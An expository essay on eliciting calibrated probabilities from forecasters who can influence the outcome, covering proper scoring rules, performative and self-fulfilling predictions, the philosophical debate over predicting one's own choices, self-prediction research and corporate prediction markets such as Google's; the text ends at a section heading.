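# Eliciting calibrated probabilities when the forecaster can affect the outcome

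## When a forecaster can change the answer

A director asks a software manager for the probability that her own team will ship its new product by the end of June, and she answers 60%. This is probability elicitation, which means getting a person to state a belief as a probability through questions, scores, payments or bets. Statisticians also use the term for more than single events. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) includes whole probability distributions for uncertain quantities in its definition, and its main example is a panel of experts estimating how common long-term illness will become among elderly people in the UK.

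Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. But the manager can move engineers onto the product, drop features, or decide in the last week of June that it is not ready. Her answer may also change what the director does next.

One launch, on time or late, cannot prove a 60% forecast wrong, so the usual test needs many forecasts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the person gave them. If someone gives many statements an 80% probability, about 80% of them should turn out true; a share of only 70% would indicate overconfidence, and 95% underconfidence. In their review, they found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were poorly calibrated, usually because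 they were overconfident. When people gave ranges that should have held the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. This makes little practical difference to a weather forecaster, who can adjust only her forecasts, but a manager can also adjust the events. If she gives each of ten products a 90% chance of launching and then forces nine of them to launch, however much quality suffers, she is perfectly calibrated.

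### Why honesty pays when the event is fixed

Calibration can be judged only after many forecasts, but a score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest in each one. The best-known score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system more closely than the weather. It is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather, so a forecaster may announce something he does not believe. Brier wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

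The Brier score for a single yes-or-no event is now commonly defined as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the single-event score. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

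Suppose for the moment that the June launch is as far outside the manager's control as rain. She believes 60%.

- If she reports 0.6, she has a 60% chance of losing (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and a 40% chance of losing 0.6² = 0.36. Her expected loss is 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.
- If she reports 0.9 to sound confident, she has a 60% chance of losing 0.01 and a 40% chance of losing 0.81. Her expected loss is 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

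The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which her report cannot change. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the director penalizes the manager by the gap between her report and the outcome, without squaring it. If she believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives her an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 1 gives her 0.40, so she does best by claiming certainty.

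A scoring rule is proper if an honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

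The arithmetic so far keeps p fixed while r varies. When the manager compares reporting 0.6 with reporting 0.9, the launch has a 60% chance in both calculations. This assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the predicted event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in a 1956 paper on the value of information. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes him and describes the condition as one that most later work leaves unstated. It is easy to overlook that the condition also covers the person asking. A director who hears 60% and sends over two more engineers breaks it, just as a manager who works through the weekend does.

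McCarthy's model forecaster was a weatherman, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. McCarthy later considered people who can affect the result. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his paper had asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would both reveal his real probabilities and run the experiments his client would have wanted. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. This led McCarthy to conjecture that when a result depends entirely on one contractor's actions, the only way to make him try as hard as the owner would is to sell him the business. McCarthy admitted that he had no precise theorem in mind, and the conjecture is more about effort than honest reporting. But it points to a difficulty for the director, because once the manager can affect the launch, a payment tied to the launch date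 rewards work as well as information.

### Acting, announcing and choosing

A self-influencing question is one whose answer the forecaster can change by acting or by publishing the forecast. McCarthy's condition can fail in three ways, which need different remedies.

The forecaster may act on the event. A student who gives herself a 70% chance of passing Friday's exam can still affect the result by studying tonight. Her influence is the same whether or not anyone else hears her forecast. To forecast honestly, she has to account for how much she will study.

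Announcing a forecast may change what other people do. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the radio predicts a traffic jam, drivers take other roads, and the jam doesn't form. The sealed envelope would help here, because drivers wouldn't hear the forecast.

The event may also be a choice the forecaster hasn't made yet. Suppose a friend asks how likely you are to come to dinner on Saturday, and you haven't decided. The outcome may depend only on what you decide, whereas the student's passing also depends on skill and luck.

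Announcing a prediction can change the probability of an event without settling the outcome. Earlier philosophers tended to call a prediction reflexive, meaning that it affects its own truth, only if announcing it was enough to settle the matter. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that a change in the probability is enough. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among those who have decided, and ten undecided voters will each choose by tossing a coin. Jones can win only if all ten choose him, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Jones leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten undecided voters. The broadcast raises Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9% without making his victory certain.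 Kopec calls a prediction that raises the chance of the event in this way weakly self-fulfilling, and one that lowers it weakly self-frustrating.

His main concern is what such a prediction can prove when it comes true. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, the probability that X wins is 3/4 if her theory is right and 1/4 if it is wrong, a ratio of 3 in favour of the theory. If she announces the prediction and B votes for X on hearing it, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio drops to 2. Other reactions among the voters can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 the successful prediction counts against the theory. If the announcement guarantees the result, the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence for the theory.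 Similarly, if the manager said that ten launches would be on time and nine were, she may have forecast well or pushed her team to meet the dates, and the director cannot tell which from the record alone.

One person can hold all three positions at once. The manager can act by moving engineers. Other people may also react to her 60% forecast. The sales staff may book a trade fair because of it, and the team may work harder or lose heart. The answer also depends partly on a choice she hasn't made yet, because she decides whether a product with eleven known bugs counts as ready. People inside AI companies who estimate the chance of a coordinated slowdown can be in the same situation.

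### Response curves and self-consistent forecasts

A forecaster can influence some events by announcing a probability for them. The response curve gives the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement, for each probability the forecaster might announce. For rain the curve is flat, because the chance of rain is the same whatever the forecaster says.

Suppose the chance that the manager's launch ships by June is 0.2 plus half the probability she announces. If she announces 0%, sales staff book nothing, the team loses focus, and the chance is 20%. If she announces 90%, everyone works together and the chance rises to 65%, still well short of 90%. If she announces 40%, the chance is also 40%. This makes 40% a self-consistent forecast, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. The forecast can be found by setting the announcement a equal to the resulting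 chance: a = 0.2 + 0.5a, so a = 0.4. She could also reach it by publicly revising her forecast each time to the chance that her last announcement produced. From 90% she would revise to 65%, then to 52.5%, then to about 46%, halving the distance to 40% each time.

In this example, the manager's belief about June depends on which probability she announces. The only one she could announce and still believe is 40%.

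The 40% is a fixed point of the curve. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty. A curve with no jumps has at least one fixed point. It has exactly one if changing the announcement always changes the chance by a smaller amount.

Steeper response curves can have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts of a bank run affect whether readers withdraw their money, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable. Announcing 50% would produce a true chance of about 48%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast to match would lower it towards 10%. Announcing 70% would produce about 72%, and the same corrections would raise the forecast towards 90%. Both 10% and 90% would be accurate if announced,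 so accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank probably fails at 90%.

A curve with a jump may have no self-consistent forecast. In a stylised example from Boeken and colleagues, a large Covid outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose distancing only if the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or less allows it, so every possible forecast is wrong. The sharp threshold causes the problem. If officials responded gradually, so that the chance of an outbreak fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the published forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would be self-consistent.

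To give a self-consistent forecast, a real manager would have to know the curve. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that their expert does, but a manager usually has only a rough idea of how her staff will react to a forecast. She would also have to want to report the fixed point, and a forecaster who only seeks the best expected score will generally report something else.

The curve is also unusual when the event is her own choice. Suppose the product is finished and she has resolved to do whatever she tells the director. She will ship if she announces 100% and won't if she announces 0%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and no evidence about the product can determine which is right.

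### Forecasts, goals, intentions and promises

"We'll ship by June" can be a forecast, a goal, an intention or a promise, and a question meant to elicit a probability can elicit any of these by accident. A forecast reports how likely the launch is. A goal is a result that someone wants and works towards, and it can be a good goal even if it is unlikely to be met. An intention is a plan that a person has settled on for her own conduct. A promise entitles someone else to hold her to it.

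The manager can consistently hold a goal, an intention, a promise and a forecast that involve different dates. Her goal is to ship in the middle of May. She intends to ship in June and has arranged the work for that. She has promised the main customer the end of July, to reduce the risk of breaking her word. Her forecast is a 60% chance of shipping in June. Only the forecast answers the director's question.

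Bad news affects them differently. Suppose a supplier slips by three weeks in April. The forecast should fall the same day, perhaps to 35%, but the goal can stay the same. She can still intend to ship in June as long as she thinks it's possible, though it might be sensible to change the plan. Her promise to the customer stands until the customer releases her from it, even if the odds change.

In a meeting, the four are easily confused. A director who wants commitment will take 60% as half-heartedness, and the manager, knowing this, may say 90%. Saying 90% may even help the manager succeed. McCarthy remarked in his letter that people often want to do what others expect of them, quite apart from any reward. But the director can no longer tell how much of the 90% is belief and how much is resolve. A promise should be kept every time, but a 90% forecast should fail about one time in ten, so a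 manager who says 90% before every launch and never misses a date is underconfident as a forecaster.

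## People asked for the odds of their own choices

A diner is choosing between red and white wine, and a friend asks how likely she is to order the red. According to the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, she has no good answer while she is still making up her mind. Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about at will.

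The claim applies only to the diner's own probability for a choice she is currently deliberating about. The friend can have a probability for the red, and the diner could have had one herself that morning, before she started thinking about it. Levi also allows her a probability for what she will order next week.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version of the claim from a strong one. While the diner is choosing between the wines, the weak version rules out her giving either one a probability of 0% or 100%, and the strong version rules out her giving them any probabilities at all.

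The strong version also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the choice. Suppose the software manager is deciding whether to ship a product. She thinks her main customer is 80% likely to renew if she ships and 30% likely if she doesn't. If she also says that renewal is 60% likely overall, she implies a 60% chance of shipping, because (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. So if she has no probability for shipping, she can't have one for renewal either. She can still have the two conditional probabilities.

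### Why bets on one's own acts don't measure belief

Levi and Spohn's main argument is about betting. One common definition of a person's probability is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and would sell the same ticket for anything above 70 cents, her probability of rain is 70%. As long as the sums are small, their size shouldn't matter, so she should also pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains.

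Now suppose the ticket is on the diner's own choice. She prefers white, but would drink red if paid more than $4. Two tickets on red turn out very differently with the numbers Rabinowicz uses to reconstruct Spohn's argument.

- The first costs $10 and pays $15 if she drinks red. The profit is $5, which is enough to change her mind, so she buys the ticket and drinks red.
- The second costs $4 and pays $6. The profit is only $2, so she turns it down and drinks white.

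Both tickets cost two-thirds of their payout. Someone betting on rain would accept both or refuse both, but the diner cares only about the size of the profit.

She would pay almost $11 for the ticket that pays $15 on red, because she could then order red and still make over $4. She would also sell the same ticket for one cent, drink white and keep the cent. For a bet on rain, her highest buying price and lowest selling price should be the same, but here they are about $11 and one cent because she can make either side of the bet win. An observer could use these prices to work out how much she prefers white, but not how likely she thought she was to order it.

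Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option a person already prefers. For example, a diner who prefers white wine to red can buy a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks white. She can buy or refuse the ticket and drink either wine, which gives her four options. At any price below $10, her best option is to buy the ticket and drink white. At $10 she breaks even, so that is her fair price, which would make her probability 100% for white and 0% for red.

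Levi finds this result unacceptable. He also holds that if someone is certain she won't do something, it isn't one of her options. If so, the diner's only option is white. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, so no one could ever use principles of rational choice to reject anything. Levi avoids this by denying that the diner has probabilities for the two wines.

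Spohn's other argument doesn't depend on bets. To choose a wine, the diner needs to know how much she would enjoy each one. She doesn't need to know how likely she is to order each one, because she will order the one she likes best whatever those probabilities are. If she doesn't need the probabilities to decide, Spohn sees no reason to attribute them to her. Levi agrees that she doesn't need them, but he doesn't think having them would be incoherent, as long as nobody uses them to calculate which option is best.

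### Which premises fail

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that bets don't measure a person's beliefs about her own choices. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why by comparing gambles to a bank of switches. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that we can measure a person's beliefs through the gambles she accepts. Each gamble is like a switch she can turn on or off, and the pattern of settings reveals what she believes. A bet on how she will set one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it that way.

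But it doesn't follow that she has no belief about what she will do. Rabinowicz concludes that we should not equate probabilities with betting prices when offering the bet would change the probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives an example that involves no choice. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying. The bet is a bad measure of his belief, but he obviously had the belief before anyone offered the bet.

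Spohn's argument also assumes that the diner is certain to drink red once she has bought the first ticket. Rabinowicz points out that betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. The diner might buy the ticket for red and then find that she can't bring herself to drink it. To rule this out, she would have to be certain that she will act rationally. If she can also work out which act is rational, she would then be certain of her choice, which isn't allowed under the weak version of the claim.

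Rabinowicz makes a similar objection to Levi. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but that doesn't make him willing to accelerate if he has any doubt about changing lanes. Likewise, the diner may be willing to buy a $10 ticket and drink white without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Levi replies that his example leaves no room for doubt, because buying the ticket and drinking white is a single option that she can choose. If she is unsure which wine she will drink, he says, she is predicting and no longer deliberating.

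This reply preserves Levi's conclusion about betting prices, but it makes his example a special case. Real decisions often take days, and people change their minds. Hájek describes someone choosing between jobs at two universities. The dean at one of them then raises the salary by $10,000. It seems natural for the person choosing to think he is now more likely to take that job, although he is still deliberating.

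Hájek also rejects Levi's step from having probabilities to being certain of choosing well. A rational person can have some doubt about her own rationality. She might also be certain that she will pick the best option without yet knowing which one it is, and she may be deliberating to find out. Finally, Levi treats an option as unavailable if she is certain she won't take it. It is still available in the ordinary sense, because she could take it. The diner, for example, can order the white even if she is certain she will order the red.

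Rabinowicz responds to Spohn's claim that the probabilities are useless by suggesting that they help people decide what to think about. If I am very unlikely to move to another country this year, I needn't spend an evening comparing its schools. Some theories of decision also use these probabilities directly. In Brian Skyrms's model, which Hájek describes, deliberation mostly consists of changing them. A person starts with a probability for each option, works out which options look better than her current mixture of options, and raises their probabilities. She repeats this until one option's probability is close to 100% or the probabilities stop changing.

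Rabinowicz constructs a bet that could measure a diner's probability of ordering red wine. A ticket pays $1 if she orders red, and she is asked to trade it for 60 cents without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If her probability for red is 50%, she expects to lose 10 cents by buying and gain 10 cents by selling. If she judges deals by their worst case, she will refuse this one and accept only a price of 50 cents. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the deal gives her no reason to prefer either wine. This works only if she has no idea which side is more likely. Rabinowicz admits that people usually have some idea, and that this isn't a promising way to elicit probabilities in practice.

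### What survives of the argument

So people can have probabilities for their own choices, but it is still odd to ask for one while they are deciding.

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your beliefs. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your mind to the question about the weather. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price argue that questions about a current choice work similarly. When the friend asks the diner to predict whether she will order the red, the diner instead considers whether to order it.

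Hájek finds it strange that the diner should be the only person at the table without a probability for her choice, since she has all the evidence her friends have and can also notice that she is leaning towards the red. He finds it equally strange that her probability should vanish when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, discovered new evidence over lunch, and is now thinking it over in the garden. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, because she hasn't reached her next view yet. Her opinion, rather than anyone else's, is unsettled because she has privileged access to the evidence.

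Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. We could say that Marple still has her old probability with a warning attached, or that she temporarily has none. The choice hardly matters when we are asking people for probabilities, because a number collected during the walk in the garden will soon be out of date either way.

The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's claim but accepts a related principle, that someone in the middle of deciding may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. This may be the most useful result of the debate. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argues that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to what causes those acts, so she can create evidence that outweighs what she had before. A smoker's five failed attempts to quit are good evidence that he will fail again. But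 they aren't a reason to light a cigarette, and if he is deciding now whether to light one, he can settle the matter by not doing it.

*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) criticizes Hájek for neglecting this side of the problem. It describes the disputed claim as saying that when we deliberate, we cannot rationally take account of evidence about what we are likely to do, and it finds a real puzzle there for all agents. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a complete ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but argues that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters for someone who knows she is neither. A smoker who predicts that he will buy cigarettes whenever he passes the shop can sensibly walk home another way, but it would be strange for him to treat the prediction as permission to buy them.

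A decision also gives a person a view of the future, but *Prediction and Decision* (2026) says that this view rests on her reasons for acting, while a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You predict that you will go, although you haven't decided to.

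Some people's choices can't be predicted correctly if they are told the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that it won't always be possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. Suppose the diner always reads her friend's prediction and orders the other wine. Then any firm prediction her friend announces will be wrong, as with the Covid forecast that triggered social distancing.

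### How well people predict themselves

Most practical questions about a person's conduct concern next week or next year, and even Levi allows probabilities for those. Ramsey gave the example "Shall I be able to keep it up?" and thought people could ask it by treating their future self as someone separate. Psychologists have compared many such predictions with what people later did.

In *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others* (1990), Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross asked university students at the start of the academic year to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would drop a course, choose a major or decide to live off campus. The students were 84% sure of their answers on average, but they were wrong nearly twice as often as this implied. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong about 15% of the time. They were most overconfident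 when they predicted something that few students do.

The errors also tend to flatter the person making the prediction. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked roughly 250 Cornell students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% did, so the students overestimated their peers by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40. The same pattern appeared when students predicted how much of a $5 payment they would give to charity. They predicted $2.44 for themselves and $1.83 for others, but those who actually faced the choice gave $1.53.

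Self-knowledge can still be useful. In a later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased on average than their predictions about others, but better at distinguishing those who would act from those who wouldn't. A student who says 90% is more likely to buy a daffodil than one who says 60%, even if both numbers are much too high. Someone collecting these forecasts could therefore lower them all and still learn from the differences between them.

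Koehler and Poon (2006), in *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions*, offer an explanation for the optimism. When people predict their behaviour, they give too much weight to how strongly they now intend to do something and too little to what will make it easy or hard to do. A student who cares a lot about a charity may feel certain he will buy a daffodil, but he can only buy one if he is carrying cash and walks past the stall.

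This fits Joyce's principle well. Someone deciding whether to act may reasonably ignore her record of failing to act, but if she forecasts next month in the same frame of mind, she leaves out some of the best evidence she has. The smoker can decide not to light this cigarette, but he can't make all of next month's decisions now, and his five failed attempts are highly relevant to those.

### Completion dates

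Likewise, people underestimate how long their own work will take, even though they know that similar tasks took longer than planned. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, with 27 days if everything went as well as possible and 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 56 days on average, a week longer than the average worst case. Fewer than a third of them finished by the date they had predicted.

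In another study, which the same researchers published in 1995, each student named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. If the students had been calibrated, half would have finished by the first date and nearly all by the last. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

These students were too optimistic about when they would finish, even though they wanted to finish early and had a great deal of control over the result, since they could work harder to meet a date they had announced. The control seems to have encouraged them to think about their plans, which left out illness, other courses and computer trouble. Students who predicted completion times for other people didn't share this optimism. The bias also largely disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience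 of similar tasks to the current one. Remembering the past wasn't enough on its own, because people are good at finding reasons why the last delay was unusual.

Employees are often optimistic about their own company's projects too, so a director who wants to know when a product will ship should be wary of a date taken straight from the plan, even if the manager is sincere.

### When the question changes the act

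Asking people to predict their own behavior may change it. A person who has predicted that she will give blood, for example, may feel that she ought to turn up. In the experiments so far, researchers have assumed that asking students for a prediction doesn't affect what they do some weeks later.

In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, Sherman (1980) telephoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana and asked them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About 48% predicted they would. When a different caller later made the request, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of a group that hadn't.

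The predictions were 17 percentage points higher than what the first group did, but 44 points higher than what people would have done without the question, so asking for the forecast removed most of the error. A researcher who checked only the people he had asked would have concluded that they were somewhat optimistic, and would have badly overestimated how many others in Bloomington would do the same.

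Asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it, which is known as the self-prophecy effect. Many researchers now call it the question-behaviour effect, because questions about intentions can have a similar influence. It attracted attention as a cheap way to encourage good behaviour. Shortly before the 1984 US presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues asked a small group of students whether they would vote (*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, 1987). About 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of a control group of students.

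Later results were weaker. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with a much larger sample and found no reliable increase in turnout. Several reviews have since combined the published experiments and measured the effect in standard deviations. This measure is easier to picture with an example, such as an act that 50% of people would do without being asked.

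| Review | Average effect | What 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues (2016) | 0.24 | about 60% |
| Wilding and colleagues (2016) | 0.14 | about 56% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) | 0.09 | about 54% |

In *The Question-Behavior Effect: Genuine Effect or Spurious Phenomenon?*, Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed only randomized trials of health behaviour and also found signs of publication bias. Experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published, so the published average is probably too high. The reviewers leave open whether a real effect remains after allowing for this bias.

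The effect of merely asking is therefore probably small, and Sherman's 27-point difference is a poor guide to its usual size. For most surveys, optimistic answers are a much bigger problem than the influence of the question. But most of these experiments involve a single question from a stranger, with no consequences for being wrong. If the manager's director is asking, or the manager's bonus depends on her answer, she has much stronger reasons to make her forecast come true.

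### Paying people to predict themselves

In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) work out what happens when someone pays a person for an accurate forecast of her own behaviour. They imagine a worker who will photograph a certain place tomorrow, either in the daytime or at night. The client wants to know which, so he asks her today for the probability of each and pays her tomorrow according to a scoring rule she knows in advance.

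Her preferences depend on the weather. She thinks there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. The value of each option to her, before any payment for the forecast, is as follows.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The client uses the spherical scoring rule, another strictly proper rule, with a maximum reward of 5. The rule pays her 5 times the probability she gave to what she does, divided by the square root of the sum of her squared probabilities. Her best plan is to work in the daytime unless it rains, so she should declare a 90% chance of daytime and 10% of night. She will then receive 4.97 if she works in the daytime and 0.55 if she works at night.

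If it rains tomorrow, working at night is worth 8 to her, plus 0.55 for the forecast. Working in the daytime is worth only the 4.97 she gets for the forecast, so she works at night, as she planned. If it is sunny or cloudy, she prefers the daytime. Oka and colleagues call her declaration self-fulfilling because, once she has made it, acting in her own interest produces the probabilities she declared.

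They prove that this holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, if the worker finds the declaration and plan that are best for her overall and is right about the chances of outside events such as rain. First, any plan she makes implies some probabilities, and a strictly proper rule pays her most on average for declaring those. Second, if she would want to abandon the plan once she saw the weather, a plan that included this change would have been better from the start, so the original plan wasn't her best one. They also prove the converse, that if the rule isn't strictly proper, some possible worker's best declaration won't match what she will do.

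Finding the best plan can take a lot of calculation when there are many options, but Oka and colleagues give a shortcut. The worker starts with any declaration and keeps revising it to match what she would then do, until it stops changing. In their simulations, this took about two rounds on average and gave her at least 92% of the best possible result. The final declaration is always self-fulfilling, even if it isn't the best one.

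The worker declares probabilities for her own acts, the client pays her for accuracy, and her declarations turn out to be right. But the rule makes them right partly by changing what she does, so it may not be a complete answer to Levi and Spohn.

Suppose the client doubles the maximum reward to 10 and everything else stays the same. Her best declaration is now a 100% chance of daytime. If it rains, the 10 she gets for keeping to her forecast is more than the 8 she would get from working at night, so she goes out in the rain and takes a photograph she would rather not take. Her forecast is perfectly accurate again, but to earn the 10 she has given up work that was worth 8 to her.

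Any strictly proper rule gives the worker a reason to make her choice more predictable, because it pays more, on average, for an honest forecast of 100% than for an honest forecast of 90%. Unlike a weather forecaster, she can affect the event, and she will if the reward is large enough. If nothing outside her control affected her choice, her best forecast would always be 0% or 100%.

In between, the reward can leave the answer undetermined. With a maximum reward of 8.5, the worker could declare 90% and work at night when it rains, or declare 100% and always work in the daytime. Both declarations are self-fulfilling, and by the same arithmetic they are worth almost the same to her, about 16.5 each. The client could therefore receive either number from a worker with the same preferences and beliefs about the weather.

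### Belief or commitment

In the first version of the example, the worker's 90% forecast reflects her belief that there is a 10% chance of rain, and she would have behaved the same way without the payment. With the larger reward, she also believes her 100% forecast, but it is true because she has committed herself to it. The client can't see this difference from her accuracy, which is perfect in both cases. He could find out by offering different workers different rewards. If the forecasts become more extreme as the reward increases, he is paying for commitment.

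A client may be happy for people to make their own forecasts come true. An electricity company planning its supply might gladly pay customers to be predictable, and Oka and colleagues have uses like this in mind. Such behaviour is much less useful to a director who wants to know whether a product is in trouble. If he pays the manager enough for an accurate launch forecast, she can announce a 100% chance of missing June and then make sure she misses it. Oka and colleagues mention earlier work on this danger, in which a worker deliberately finishes a project late to fulfil her own prediction.

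A question is most likely to measure what someone believes when the payment is small compared with what she already has at stake in the act. It also helps if the act is some way off and much of the uncertainty is outside her control. The manager's forecast of how many bugs her testers will find before June mostly expresses a belief, but if the director asks her on 29 June whether she will approve the launch the next day, he is asking her to make a decision.

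She might still honestly answer "60%" on that day. She may be waiting for two test results due overnight, planning to approve the launch if both are good, which she thinks is 60% likely. Or she may have all the information she needs and be leaning towards approval. The director can tell these cases apart by asking what would have to happen for her to say no. In the first case, she can give him her rule and a probability for the test results, and he can check both. In the second, she can only tell him which way she is leaning, and his question may lead her to decide.

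## Traders who can decide what they bet on

A director who doubts the manager's answer can also ask the rest of the company, for example by running a prediction market where employees trade shares that pay $1 if the product ships by June and nothing if it doesn't. If the shares trade at 60 cents, the director can read the price as a 60% chance. A programmer who knows of a serious bug can make money by selling shares, which pushes the price down, and she doesn't have to tell her boss about it in person.

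She works on the product, so she knows about the bug and can choose whether to fix it before June. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) give the example of a congressional staffer, who may know how an important vote will go and can also influence it.

### Google's markets on its own goals

Google ran some of the largest company prediction markets. Its employees made about 70,000 trades in 270 markets between April 2005 and September 2007, with 1,465 people taking part. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed these trades along with smaller sets from Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Cowgill had helped create the Google markets while he worked there.

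In the main markets, traders bet on whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching chat within Gmail by the end of the quarter or reaching a certain number of users. Google officially advised setting goals that staff would meet about 65% of the time. The markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide goals, and any employee could trade. Traders used play money, which Google converted into raffle tickets at the end of each quarter. The prizes came to $10,000 a quarter, or roughly $25 to $100 per active trader.

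Prices were fairly well calibrated. Shares trading below 20 cents paid off slightly more often than their price implied, and more expensive shares slightly less often. On questions about demand, the market forecasts had a 27% lower squared error than the forecasts of the product managers who had helped design the markets.

The biggest problem was that traders were too optimistic. Shares in outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 cents on average, and shares in projects finishing on time by 24 cents. If nothing else was wrong with the price, a share in an on-time finish that sold for 80 cents implied a probability of about 56%. In markets on demand and product quality, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. In markets on outside news, traders were too pessimistic by about 11 cents.

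Traders were most optimistic about the outcomes over which Google's employees had the most control. Some may have bet on their projects to impress management. But much of the optimism was probably sincere, like that of the students who predicted when they would finish their theses. After Google's share price rose by 2%, traders paid 3 or 4 cents more for good outcomes, and the effect disappeared within two days. People trying to impress their bosses would have no obvious reason to bet differently when the share price rose. New employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were also more optimistic than their colleagues.

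The bias shrank from about 20 cents at the beginning of the period to almost nothing by the end. Traders with good records tended to bet against the optimists and keep trading, while those who did badly were more likely to stop.

### Project members and their neighbours

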